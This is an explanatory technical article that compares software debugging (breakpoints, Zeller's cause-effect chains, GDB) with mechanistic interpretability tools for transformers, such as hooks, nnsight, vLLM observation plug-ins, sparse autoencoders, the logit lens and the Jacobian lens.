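# Lessons from software debugging tools for inspecting neural networks

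## What a debugger needs from a program, and what a transformer offers

Debugging means finding out why a program goes wrong and fixing it. Programmers look for the cause with a debugger, a tool that runs another program under the user's control. Ubuntu's manual page for GDB, a long-established debugger for C and related languages, lists four main uses: start a program, stop it when a given condition holds, examine what has happened, and change something in the program as an experiment. A few commands cover everyday use: `break` sets a breakpoint, where the program should stop; `print` shows a value; and `step` runs the next line. Python debuggers work in much the same way, judging by the description in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026).

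A neural network is a program in the sense that a computer runs it to turn an input into an output. Developers write the training procedure, but they don't write the parameters (or weights), the very large set of numbers that the procedure adjusts and that give the finished network its abilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how those numbers produce the abilities, and many of their methods resemble debugger commands. They halt a network partway, read its internal values, overwrite some of them and see what happens to the output. Most of the networks they study are transformers, the design behind current large language models. The comparison with debugging holds only to the extent that a network has the properties that debuggers rely on in a program.

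### From defect to failure

Andreas Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) describes how a program comes to fail. A programmer creates a defect, which is a piece of wrong code. When some input causes the computer to execute the defect, the result is an infection, which is a wrong value in the program state (the values of all the program's variables at one moment). Later steps compute with the wrong value and spread the infection. A failure occurs when the infection affects something a user can observe.

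A small C program called `sample`, which sorts numbers, shows the whole chain from defect to infection to failure. Zeller's *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains* gives the code and two runs. The command `sample 9 8 7` correctly prints 7 8 9, but `sample 11 14` prints 0 11. The program puts its numbers in an array `a` and then calls a sorting function with `shell_sort(a, argc)`. The defect is passing `argc`, which is one too large because it counts every word on the command line, including the program's own name. Given two numbers, the function therefore sorts three cells. The third cell, `a[2]`, lies beyond the end of the array and happens to hold a 0, which is the infection. Sorting moves the 0 to the front, and the program prints the first two cells, 0 and 11, which is the failure the user sees.

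The successful run executes the same defect. The function sorts four cells instead of three, and the fourth holds a leftover 1961. That number sorts to the end, where the program never prints it. Later steps can mask an infection in this way, so correct output is weak evidence of correct code. But each failure comes from an infection, and each infection from a defect, so most of debugging consists of following this chain backwards from the failure.

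### What the tools rely on

The search can be enormous. Zeller shows one state of the GNU C compiler with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them, one of which makes the compiler crash. A full run passes through millions or billions of such states. Programmers cope because ordinary programs have properties that make the search easier.

Programmers choose variable names, and a name like `argc` or `size` suggests what the value should be. Execution also has a current line, so a programmer can stop the program at a specific line or find the line that wrote a wrong value. Control flow, the order in which lines run, differs between inputs because if-statements and loops can run code for one input that never runs for another. A programmer can list the lines that ran only in the failing run and start reading there, although Zeller classes such differences as anomalies, which may or may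 not be causes.

Runs also have to be repeatable. Zeller defines a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. Showing that an event is a cause requires two runs that differ only in that event. If the program's results also vary by chance, comparing the two runs can't show that the event made the difference.

Finally, a debugger needs a test that returns pass or fail. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller starts on `sample` with the hypothesis that the program works, which predicts the output "11 14". The observed output is "0 11", so he rejects the hypothesis. This is easy because everybody knows what sorting means. Where no formal specification exists, Zeller writes in the 2003 paper, "there are no errors, only surprises". The same paper draws a distinction between causes and errors that matters a good deal for neural networks. Experiments alone can establish that a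 value caused an output, but establishing that the value was wrong requires a specification.

### One forward pass, step by step

A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output, through its layers in a fixed order. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation in transformers that generate text.

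A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output.

The first of a layer's two parts is attention, which consists of several heads working side by side. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a weight *a*<sub>ij</sub> for every position *j* up to and including *i*. The weights are positive and sum to one, and they depend on how well the vector at *i* matches the vector at *j* under matrices learned in training. The head multiplies each vector *x*<sub>j</sub> by another learned matrix, *W*<sub>OV</sub>, and outputs the weighted sum Σ *a*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *W*<sub>OV</sub>. For example, a head can bring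 information about a name early in a sentence to the position where the network must predict a pronoun.

The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out; only attention mixes information across tokens. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix *W*<sub>in</sub>, applies a simple nonlinear function *g* to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix *W*<sub>out</sub>. The numbers between the two matrices are the outputs of its neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step that modern models apply before each part, a layer does this to the vector *x* of one token:

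```
x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)
x_new = x_mid + g(x_mid · W_in) · W_out
```

After the last layer, another matrix converts the final vector into one score for each vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random, and appends it to the text. It then starts another pass to produce the next token, so a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of passes.

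Every part only adds to the stream, so a candidate word's score is a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. Ferrando and colleagues use this to measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction. A component is any part that researchers can test by itself, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. The measure covers only direct contributions, so if a head matters because a later MLP transforms its output, that effect is counted as the MLP's.

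DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an openly released model examined in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), shows the scale of current models. It has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of which are used to process any one token. It keeps four parallel residual streams instead of the standard one, and each stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The study records the streams at both parts of every layer, which makes 86 points and about 1.4 million numbers per token, not counting anything inside the heads and MLPs.

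### What the numbers stand for

An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes during a forward pass. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) matches neural network terms to software terms. The parameters correspond to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program state, and a neuron or a direction in activation space to a variable. A person reverse-engineering compiled software also has no variable names, and must work out which stretches of memory belong together before asking what any of them means.

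An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction in this activation space is a particular weighted combination of those numbers. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as such a direction. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Olah is not satisfied with this kind of definition, because "meaningful property" tends to mean meaningful to people, which would exclude any feature for which people have no concept. The alternative definition, that features are whatever independent units the representation breaks into, is vaguer. Neither definition gives a procedure for telling when all the features have been found.

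If each feature had its own neuron, reading a network would be much like printing variables. Some neurons, such as the car detectors in the image network InceptionV1, come close to this, but many do not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span more than one layer. A coding in which each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features, is called a distributed representation.

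The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once, although it causes some interference between them. To undo the overlap, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The sum only approximates the original activation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million list entries. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

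Ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. If the output changes, the component mattered for that input, at least relative to the replacement. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of some behaviour; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that the aim is to find a minimal one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that a feature is scientifically useful only when a causal test supports its interpretation. This is close to Zeller's view that observation yields facts but finding causes requires experiments.

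### The two side by side

| What a debugger relies on | Ordinary program | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| State to read and change | Available, but its shape varies and parts may be out of reach | Complete; the architecture and the text length fix its shape |
| Names | The programmer chose them | None; researchers must find the features |
| Current position | A line of code | A layer and a token position |
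| Control flow that differs between inputs | If-statements and loops | Almost none, apart from the routing to experts in some models |
| Repeatable runs | Usually, sometimes with extra tools | Yes under controlled conditions; public services often vary |
| Pass-or-fail test | Comes from a specification | No specification; researchers must devise a test |

The network does better on the first row. Zeller names the obstacles in real software: third-party code that nobody can inspect, threads running in parallel, programs spread over several machines, and pointers whose targets the debugger has to guess. Even collecting the state of a C program requires following every reference until nothing new turns up. Anyone who runs a transformer on their own machine can read or overwrite every activation in it. Two texts with the same number of tokens also produce arrays of the same size in the same order,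 so the numbers from the two runs can be matched one to one.

That regularity comes from the lack of branching. *Torch.fx* (Reed, DeVito and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a tool for capturing the structure of networks, observes that most networks are flat sequences of array operations with no if-statements or loops. Transformers fit this description except for the loop that generates tokens one at a time. Every input to a standard transformer goes through the same operations, so comparing which lines ran reveals nothing about the model. A neuron may be active on one input and inactive on another, which works partly like an if-statement, but the transformer performs the same multiplications either way.

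The exception is the mixture-of-experts model, which replaces a single MLP with many parallel ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes. This is real but coarse branching, and some of it does not depend on context. In its first few layers, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) assigns experts by a fixed function of the token's number in the vocabulary.

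A researcher who controls the machine can make a transformer's runs repeatable, but a customer of a public service usually cannot. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) notes that model services give varying answers even when the software always takes the most probable token, and traces this mostly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Other users' text does not enter the calculation; *LLM-42* (2026) stresses that each token position still receives the same inputs. The lab's modified software gave bit-identical outputs over 1,000 runs of one model, though *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that it reduced throughput by about 61.5%.

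### Two kinds of fault

People use "debugging a neural network" in two senses. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) covers both with one definition, which includes errors in a model's architecture, behaviour and training data. It is better to separate the two senses when borrowing tools from software debugging.

One sense concerns mistakes in the code that builds, trains or runs the network. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Diffusers, a Hugging Face software library. To save time, one function merges three matrices used in attention into a single matrix, which the forward pass then uses instead. The three originals stay in the model, and a popular method for further training still attaches its adjustments to them. Training then finishes without an error message, but the model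 behaves exactly as before because the forward pass no longer uses the adjusted matrices. More than a third of faults in attention code have silent or delayed symptoms, about twice the rate for older kinds of network. Still, this is an ordinary code defect, and a programmer who sets a breakpoint in the forward pass and steps through it will see that the three matrices are never used.

The other sense is unwanted learned behaviour, which is the subject from here on. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false claim about a date, and the code is correct. Stepping through the code line by line reveals no defect, since the same lines run when the model gives the right date. Something in the activations led to the false output, and those activations came from the weights, but the weights have no source code in which to look for the defect. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with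 Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that training goes from an objective to parameters with never "anything like source code in the middle". There is also no specification of what the activations in layer 20 should have been, so nobody can call one of them infected in Zeller's sense.

Zeller's definition of a cause still applies here because it needs no specification. It defines the cause of a failure as a minimal difference between the run in which the failure occurs and the closest possible run in which it does not. For the false date, the researcher might write a second prompt that leaves out only the user's claim, check that the model now gives the right date, and treat the two executions as a failing run and a passing run. The choice of the second prompt partly substitutes for a specification, and a different choice can lead to a different cause.

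## Stopping and stepping inside a forward pass

When execution reaches a breakpoint, the debugger suspends the program with its variables intact. The programmer can read or change them before the program resumes from where it stopped. The word comes from ENIAC, a 1940s computer that programmers set up by running cables between units. They pulled out a cable to stop a program midway and read its numbers. One of them, Frances Elizabeth Holberton, later recalled that this gave the breakpoint its name, according to Fontana and Petrillo's *Mapping breakpoint types* (2021).

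The GDB command `break shell_sort` halts the faulty sorting program `sample` as it enters its sorting function. If the programmer ran `sample 11 14`, `print size` then shows 3, although there are only two numbers to sort. The programmer can type `set var size = 2` and then `continue`, and the program correctly prints 11 14. This is an experiment in Zeller's sense, because the run differs from the faulty one only in the value of `size`. The programmer can also run the program line by line, using `step` to enter a called function or `next` to run the whole call at once. A breakpoint can also have a condition, so `break shell_sort if size > 100` halts the program only for long lists.

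Fontana and Petrillo compared the documentation of nine development environments, 68 research articles and the answers of 29 developers. They found different names for the same thing and grouped the terms into six main types. The last column of the table adds the nearest counterpart in a transformer.

| Type | Trigger | Effect | Nearest counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breakpoint | Execution reaches the line | Stops | A hook on one part of the network |
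| Conditional breakpoint | A chosen expression is true | Stops | An `if` in the hook's code |
| Event breakpoint | An event, such as a function call or an error | Stops | Code that runs at a chosen step of text generation |
| Thread breakpoint | A parallel thread starts or stops | Stops the program or only the thread | Code that runs for one request in a shared batch |
| Watchpoint | The program reads or changes a variable | Stops | A test on an activation's value |
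| Tracepoint | Execution reaches the line | Writes to a log without stopping | A hook that only copies an activation |

Fontana and Petrillo call the line breakpoint static, because reaching the line is enough to trigger it. They call watchpoints and conditional, event and thread breakpoints dynamic, because triggering these also depends on a value or an event. They do not count the tracepoint as a breakpoint, because it doesn't stop the program.

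### Hooks as breakpoints

Researchers run most open language models in PyTorch, a Python library that builds a network out of modules. A module is a block with its own code, such as an attention block, an MLP or a whole layer. A hook is code that researchers attach to a point in the network to read or change the activation there. PyTorch calls a forward hook when a module has finished and passes it the module's input and output. If the hook returns a new value, the rest of the network uses that value in place of the module's output. The next module does not run until the hook returns, so a hook, like a breakpoint, pauses the program at a chosen location, lets researchers inspect or change values, and then lets the program resume.

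With the nnsight library, researchers don't have to write hooks by hand. It comes from the team behind the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs large models for researchers. The example below follows the documentation for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, and edits one layer of GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, then reads a later one.

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel
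gpt2 = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with gpt2.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    gpt2.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0            # edit layer 0
    later = gpt2.transformer.h[6].output.save()    # read layer 6
    scores = gpt2.output.logits.save()             # keep the word scores
```

Layer numbering starts at 0, and `save()` keeps a value after the block ends. The variable `later` holds 768 numbers for each of the prompt's ten tokens.

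The edit runs without an error, but it erases the prompt, including the order of its words. A layer's output here is the whole residual stream up to that point, not only what the layer added to it. With that stream set to zero, every later layer receives the same vector at all ten positions, so `later` contains ten identical rows, apart from rounding.

The block also seems to use values that do not exist yet, because the model has not started when Python reaches the first line inside it. According to the documentation for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, the library copies the code in the block and exits the block without running it. It then starts the forward pass and runs the copied code in a separate thread. When that code requests the output of layer 0, the thread waits until layer 0 has finished and a PyTorch hook passes it the output. The code sets the output to zero, and the model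 continues with the zeros while the thread waits for layer 6.

The code must therefore read values in the order the network computes them. If it tries to read layer 5 and then layer 2, nnsight reports an error, because the pass has already gone beyond layer 2. A programmer who steps too far in an ordinary debugger has the same problem and usually has to restart the program.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier design of the library, in which the user defined an experiment first and executed it later, often on a remote machine, instead of taking turns in this way. The paper's project page describes an edit as extra nodes and edges in the model's graph of operations. In newer versions, the user's code receives the actual values during the pass, so an ordinary `if` can serve as the condition of a breakpoint. NDIF gives the example of an edit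 that applies only to the third token the model generates, much like a breakpoint that triggers on the third visit to a line.

Ordinary debuggers can also work on networks, since a network's forward pass is Python code. *NoPdb* (Cífka) presents a Python debugger whose breakpoints, much like hooks, run prepared code instead of waiting for someone to type commands. The debugger can capture the arguments and local variables of any function call, and Cífka has used it to display the attention of an image transformer.

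### Stepping into a module

PyTorch's built-in hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of modules, but many interesting values are computed inside them. For example, the attention weights *a*<sub>ij</sub>, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, are usually local variables inside the attention module.

nnsight reaches them with a feature called `source`, the closest thing it has to `step`. It rewrites the module's forward method so that a hook surrounds every operation. Printing `gpt2.transformer.h[0].attn.source` lists the method's lines with a name for each call. In NDIF's example, `attention_interface_0` is the call that computes attention and `self_c_proj_0` is the matrix multiplication after it. The researcher can then read or overwrite either result, as with a layer.

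These names come from the model's source code, so they change when somebody edits that code. Dumas (2025) warns that access to attention weights through `source` may break with a new release of Hugging Face Transformers, the library that contains the code of most open models. Renaming one variable is enough to break it. Module names also differ between models. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. Dumas's library, nnterp, gives modules the same names across more than 50 model variants. Another library, TransformerLens, avoids the problem by rewriting each architecture from scratch, but this takes manual work for every new model and can introduce small differences from the original.

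A change of this kind can also do damage without causing an error. The layers of Qwen and Llama models used to return a tuple whose first item was an array, and researchers wrote `output[0]` to get the array. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, these layers return the array itself, so `output[0]` gets the first prompt in the batch, and an edit meant for all the prompts changes only one. Dumas reports silent bugs in many experiments. His library caught the change on the day of the release because it tests every model it loads. It checks the shapes of outputs, whether attention weights sum to one, and whether an edit changes the final result. Anyone who relies on hooks should test that they work, though programmers rarely need to do this for breakpoints.

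### What a stop reveals

In an ordinary program, a programmer can learn something from whether a line runs, without looking at any variables. Suppose a calendar program gets 29 February wrong. The programmer sets a breakpoint inside the branch that handles leap years and runs the program for 2028. If the program never stops there, it did not treat 2028 as a leap year.

A transformer runs the same layers on every input, so hitting an unconditional breakpoint shows only that the model ran. Any other evidence has to come from the values at that point, or from whether those values meet a condition.

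Stepping into a function is much less useful in a transformer, for a related reason. A programmer divides a program into functions that each do part of the task, so stepping into `shell_sort` leads to the code that sorts. The developers of a transformer choose its modules before training, when nobody knows which algorithms the network will learn. All 12 layers of GPT-2 are instances of `GPT2Block` and run the same code with different weights. Stepping into layer 6 leads to an attention block and an MLP, and then to matrix multiplications. No line of this code corresponds to a learned step such as "find the person who has not been mentioned twice".

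Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, show what the search looks like instead. They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary are at work in an office and John hands a notebook to somebody. The model correctly completed it with "Mary". They saved the attention weights of all 448 heads in one pass, then searched them for patterns known from earlier research. In one head of layer 2, a repeated name attends back to its first occurrence, as might happen in a head that detects repetition. All 448 heads run the same code, so only the recorded values set this one apart. The pattern alone does not establish that the head helped to produce "Mary". Establishing that requires an experiment that changes the head's output.

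The loop that generates text is more like an ordinary program than a single forward pass is. The number of passes depends on what the model writes, and each pass produces a readable token. Moving from token to token with nnsight therefore follows steps the model took, although the computation inside each pass is still opaque.

### Experts as branches

Mixture-of-experts models restore some of the lost evidence. If an expert processes the token "1945", the router usually gave that expert a high score for it. A researcher can compare the experts chosen in a failing run and a passing run, much as a programmer compares the lines of code that ran in each.

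A hook on an expert's module is a poor way to stop when a particular token reaches that expert, because the module runs if any token in the batch is routed to it. Suppose the router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, evenly and independently. The chance that a given expert receives none of 100 tokens is (120/128)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.16%, so the hook triggers on almost every prompt of that length. Real routers distribute tokens less evenly, but it is still better to read the router's choice for each token. Fast implementations also often compute all the experts in one combined operation, which leaves no separate module to hook.

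A token's route also carries limited information. In the first layers of DeepSeek-V4, routing doesn't depend on context, so a token takes the same route whether the sentence is true or false. In later layers, the route reflects the router's scores but doesn't show what the expert then computes. Attention still runs in full whichever route the token takes.

### Why fast inference and hooks conflict

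A program can stay stopped at a breakpoint for hours, but a model that serves many users can't be paused for long, and the software that makes it fast is designed to run without interruption. The best-known example is vLLM, which Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, calls the most widely used open-source inference engine.

The calculations run on a GPU, a processor built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic. Normally Python sends the GPU one operation after another, which takes time. With a CUDA graph, the engine avoids most of this delay by recording the sequence of operations once and then replaying it with a single command. Python code between the operations does not run during a replay, so an ordinary hook would never trigger. To use such a hook, the engine has to give up the graph and go back to the slower method. If the hook then copies an activation to the computer's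 main memory and waits for the copy to finish, the GPU sits idle during the wait.

When requests are batched, a hook has to work out which rows of the activation belong to the request under study. When a model is split across several GPUs, some activations may not exist in full on any of them. In a common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix and a full copy of the residual stream. A tool can then read the stream from one GPU, but it must make any edit on all of them.

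Optimising compilers have long caused programmers similar trouble. They may merge or reorder lines, or remove a variable, in which case GDB's `print` command shows `<optimized out>` instead of the variable's value. FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention, also hides intermediate values. It works in small blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights, so a hook can't read it. Programmers usually compile a second, slower version of the program for debugging. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they switch to "eager" attention, which is slower but stores the weights.

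The slower version may not compute exactly the same numbers, and even a hook that only reads values can change the result. Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. Hooks at most positions left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys, the vectors a head uses to compute its attention weights, changed the output slightly in 16-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. The compiler normally merges neighbouring operations and can keep the intermediate value at higher precision, but a hook there forces the GPU to store that value in 16 bits, which rounds it.

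### What the tools cost

DMI-Lib (Yu et al., May 2026) avoids the conflict by never stopping the model. Its hook is a GPU operation, recorded as part of the graph, that copies the activation to a reserved area of GPU memory. A separate thread moves the copies to main memory while the model continues running. Fontana and Petrillo would call this hook a tracepoint, since it can record a value but the model continues with the original.

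Yu and colleagues measured the slowdown on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which answered 500 prompts from each of two collections of real conversations. With seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib had an average overhead of 3.6%, compared with 46.9% for PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for nnsight. These are the developers' own comparisons under heavy use, with more than 200 activations recorded in each pass. In a further test on a smaller model, they replaced the GPU operation with Python callbacks, and the overhead for generating a token rose from about 5% to 64%. Nearly all of that overhead came from slower computation, so losing the CUDA graph slowed generation much more than moving the data did.

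Recording everything takes a lot of storage and time under any design. At 16 bits per number, the residual streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash take up about 2.8 megabytes per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 28 gigabytes. In a test that recorded 325 activations per pass, including attention weights, while models processed prompts without generating text, DMI-Lib's overhead was between 575% and 726%, not far below the 807% of PyTorch hooks. The connection between the GPU and main memory was too slow for that much data. Skipping some of the requests reduced the overhead in one such case from 692% to 56%, but left the record incomplete.

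IBM's vLLM-Hook is a plug-in for vLLM that can read and change attention and activations. Irene Ko, one of its developers, describes it in IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* as a way to debug a model at "almost no additional cost", but Yu and colleagues found it unusable for live service. With one request per second and the output of every layer saved, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in, and later tokens took five to eight times as long. They attribute the slowdown to data copies that stall the model and prevent the use of CUDA graphs.

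The two verdicts probably concern different uses. Ko gives no figure, and IBM's documentation for *vLLM.hook* compares the plug-in with another way of extracting activations from vLLM, not with unmodified vLLM. IBM reports the plug-in's clearest advantage when the user saves only the last token's vector, in which case the delay does not grow with the length of the prompt. The plug-in can also save data without making the model wait. Saving one vector per prompt should slow the model far less than copying every layer's activations for every token.

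vLLM-Lens, another plug-in for vLLM, came out in April 2026 and also works inside the engine, but it reads and edits only the residual stream. Its developers had OPT-30B, an older model with 30 billion parameters, write 1,000 answers on one GPU while the tool saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The comparison with Transformers mostly reflects the engine, since vLLM is about ten times as fast even when nobody is observing it. The cost of observation itself was about 20%, compared with vLLM alone.

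The figure for nnsight is for version 0.6.3 and is already out of date. The same developers also tested a version still in preparation, which matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. They ran all the tests on the computing cluster they had tuned vLLM-Lens for. The advantage of vLLM-Lens for very large models is harder to dispute. On four machines with four GPUs each, it tested three lie-detecting probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes.

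All these plug-ins depend on the internals of vLLM, which changes every day. Luu counts 1,918 changes merged in June 2026, an average of 64 a day. In April, nnsight's vLLM version worked with only one vLLM release.

One answer is for a single team to maintain a fixed set of stopping places as models and engines change. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, released interp-engine to do this in August 2026. It offers 34 standard hook points, with the same names in every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, and covers models with several residual streams. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that it ran a lens, a tool that turns activations into words, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash about seven times as fast as Transformers, with the same outputs. Much of this gain, too, must come from vLLM, on which interp-engine runs by default. The names identify places in the architecture,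 so a researcher who stops at one of them still faces thousands of unlabelled numbers. But the shared names let researchers check one tool against another at the same point, and when Neuronpedia did this for more than 50 models, it found several engines returning wrong values.

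## Reading a value that has no name

GDB carries out `print size` by looking up the name in a symbol table. The compiler writes this table, and each entry links a variable's name to its type and to the place where the program keeps its value. For `size` in the sorting program `sample`, GDB finds an address and the type `int`, reads four bytes at that address and prints 3. GDB needs the type because the same four bytes read as a floating-point number give about 4.2 × 10<sup>−45</sup>. Companies often remove the table before they release a program, and GDB can then still display the bytes but can't match them to variable names and types.

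A neural network never had a symbol table, so a researcher who stops at layer 20 has no list of the features in the activation or the directions along which to read them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the design of the residual stream doesn't favour any particular set of axes. A layer can represent a concept along any direction that later layers can use, so there is no reason to expect the 17th number of an activation to mean anything by itself. Researchers have to learn or estimate such a table from data, and its entries can be wrong or missing without producing an error message.

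### Three features in two neurons

Superposition makes values hard to read even for someone who has the correct table. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, A, B and C, with directions 120 degrees apart:

```
A = (1, 0)     B = (−0.5, 0.87)     C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The researcher reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, which means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.

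| Active at strength 1 | Neuron 1, neuron 2 | Dot products with A, B, C | Negative values set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| B and C | −1, 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the readings for B and C are −0.5 instead of zero because their directions overlap with A's. The equivalent of `print neuron 1` is even less informative, since it gives −0.5 both for B alone and for C alone. Neuron 2 has different values in those two cases, but it is 0 both for A alone and for B and C together. Neuron 1 matches a feature only because A's direction happens to lie along it in this example. If all three directions turned by 20 degrees, neither neuron would match any feature.

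Setting negative dot products to zero gives the correct reading when only one feature is active. With B and C both active, this threshold picks out the right features but gives them half their true strength. It can also miss a weak feature when a strong one is active. With A at 1 and B at 0.4, the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so B is set to zero. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were, so no readout can recover them from this layer.

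The repair also relies on strengths never being negative, because A at −1 produces the same activation as B and C together. In a real network with thousands of dimensions, two directions usually overlap far less than these do, but many more features can interfere with one another. The researcher also has to find the directions first.

### The logit lens

The network does come with one labelled set of directions. They are the rows of *W*<sub>U</sub>, the matrix that produces the word scores after the last layer. The row for "spider", for example, is the direction that raises the score of "spider". A lens uses these labels to turn an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words. The simplest is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's last step early, to the residual stream *h* after some layer:

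```
logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))
```

Here `norm` is the rescaling the model applies before the last matrix. The lens needs no training, and its output is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the lens ranked words such as "been", "not" and "a" highly. "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Since "spider" is not in the prompt, the lens seems to have revealed an intermediate value on the way to the answer.

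The early words are harder to interpret. They may be what the model was predicting at that depth, or they may come from reading an activation along the wrong directions. The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the last one, which is a poor assumption early in the network. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also notes that the lens is biased towards certain tokens and fails on two model families, BLOOM and OPT. These problems aren't apparent from the output, because softmax produces a ranked list from any vector.

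### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic published a correction in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how directions in one layer translate into directions at the end of the network.

Imagine changing one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ by a tiny amount. The later layers pass the change on to the final residual stream at the same token, and attention also carries it to later tokens. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of a number at layer ℓ and a number at the end. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, that makes about 16.8 million entries. The effects vary with the prompt because the network is nonlinear, so the researchers average them over many prompts and positions:

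```
J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t
J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))
```

If *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, although ten texts were enough to beat the older lenses in their tests. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the resulting list contains words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

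On the spider prompt, the J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 of Gemma and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, before it appeared in the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order, at successively later layers.

They also compared the J-lens and the logit lens with the tuned lens, an older method that trains a separate map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. They used six sets of prompts for which they knew an unspoken intermediate concept in advance. The J-lens recovered the most intermediates on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens had learned to predict the output, so it tended to give the final answer early and was of little use for finding the steps before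 it. On a prompt for which the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards.

The J-lens also has gaps. It has one direction per vocabulary entry, so "blackmail", which takes more than one token, shows up as "black". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The readout is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the lens, because the Jacobian is only a straight-line approximation and its error grows with the number of layers it covers.

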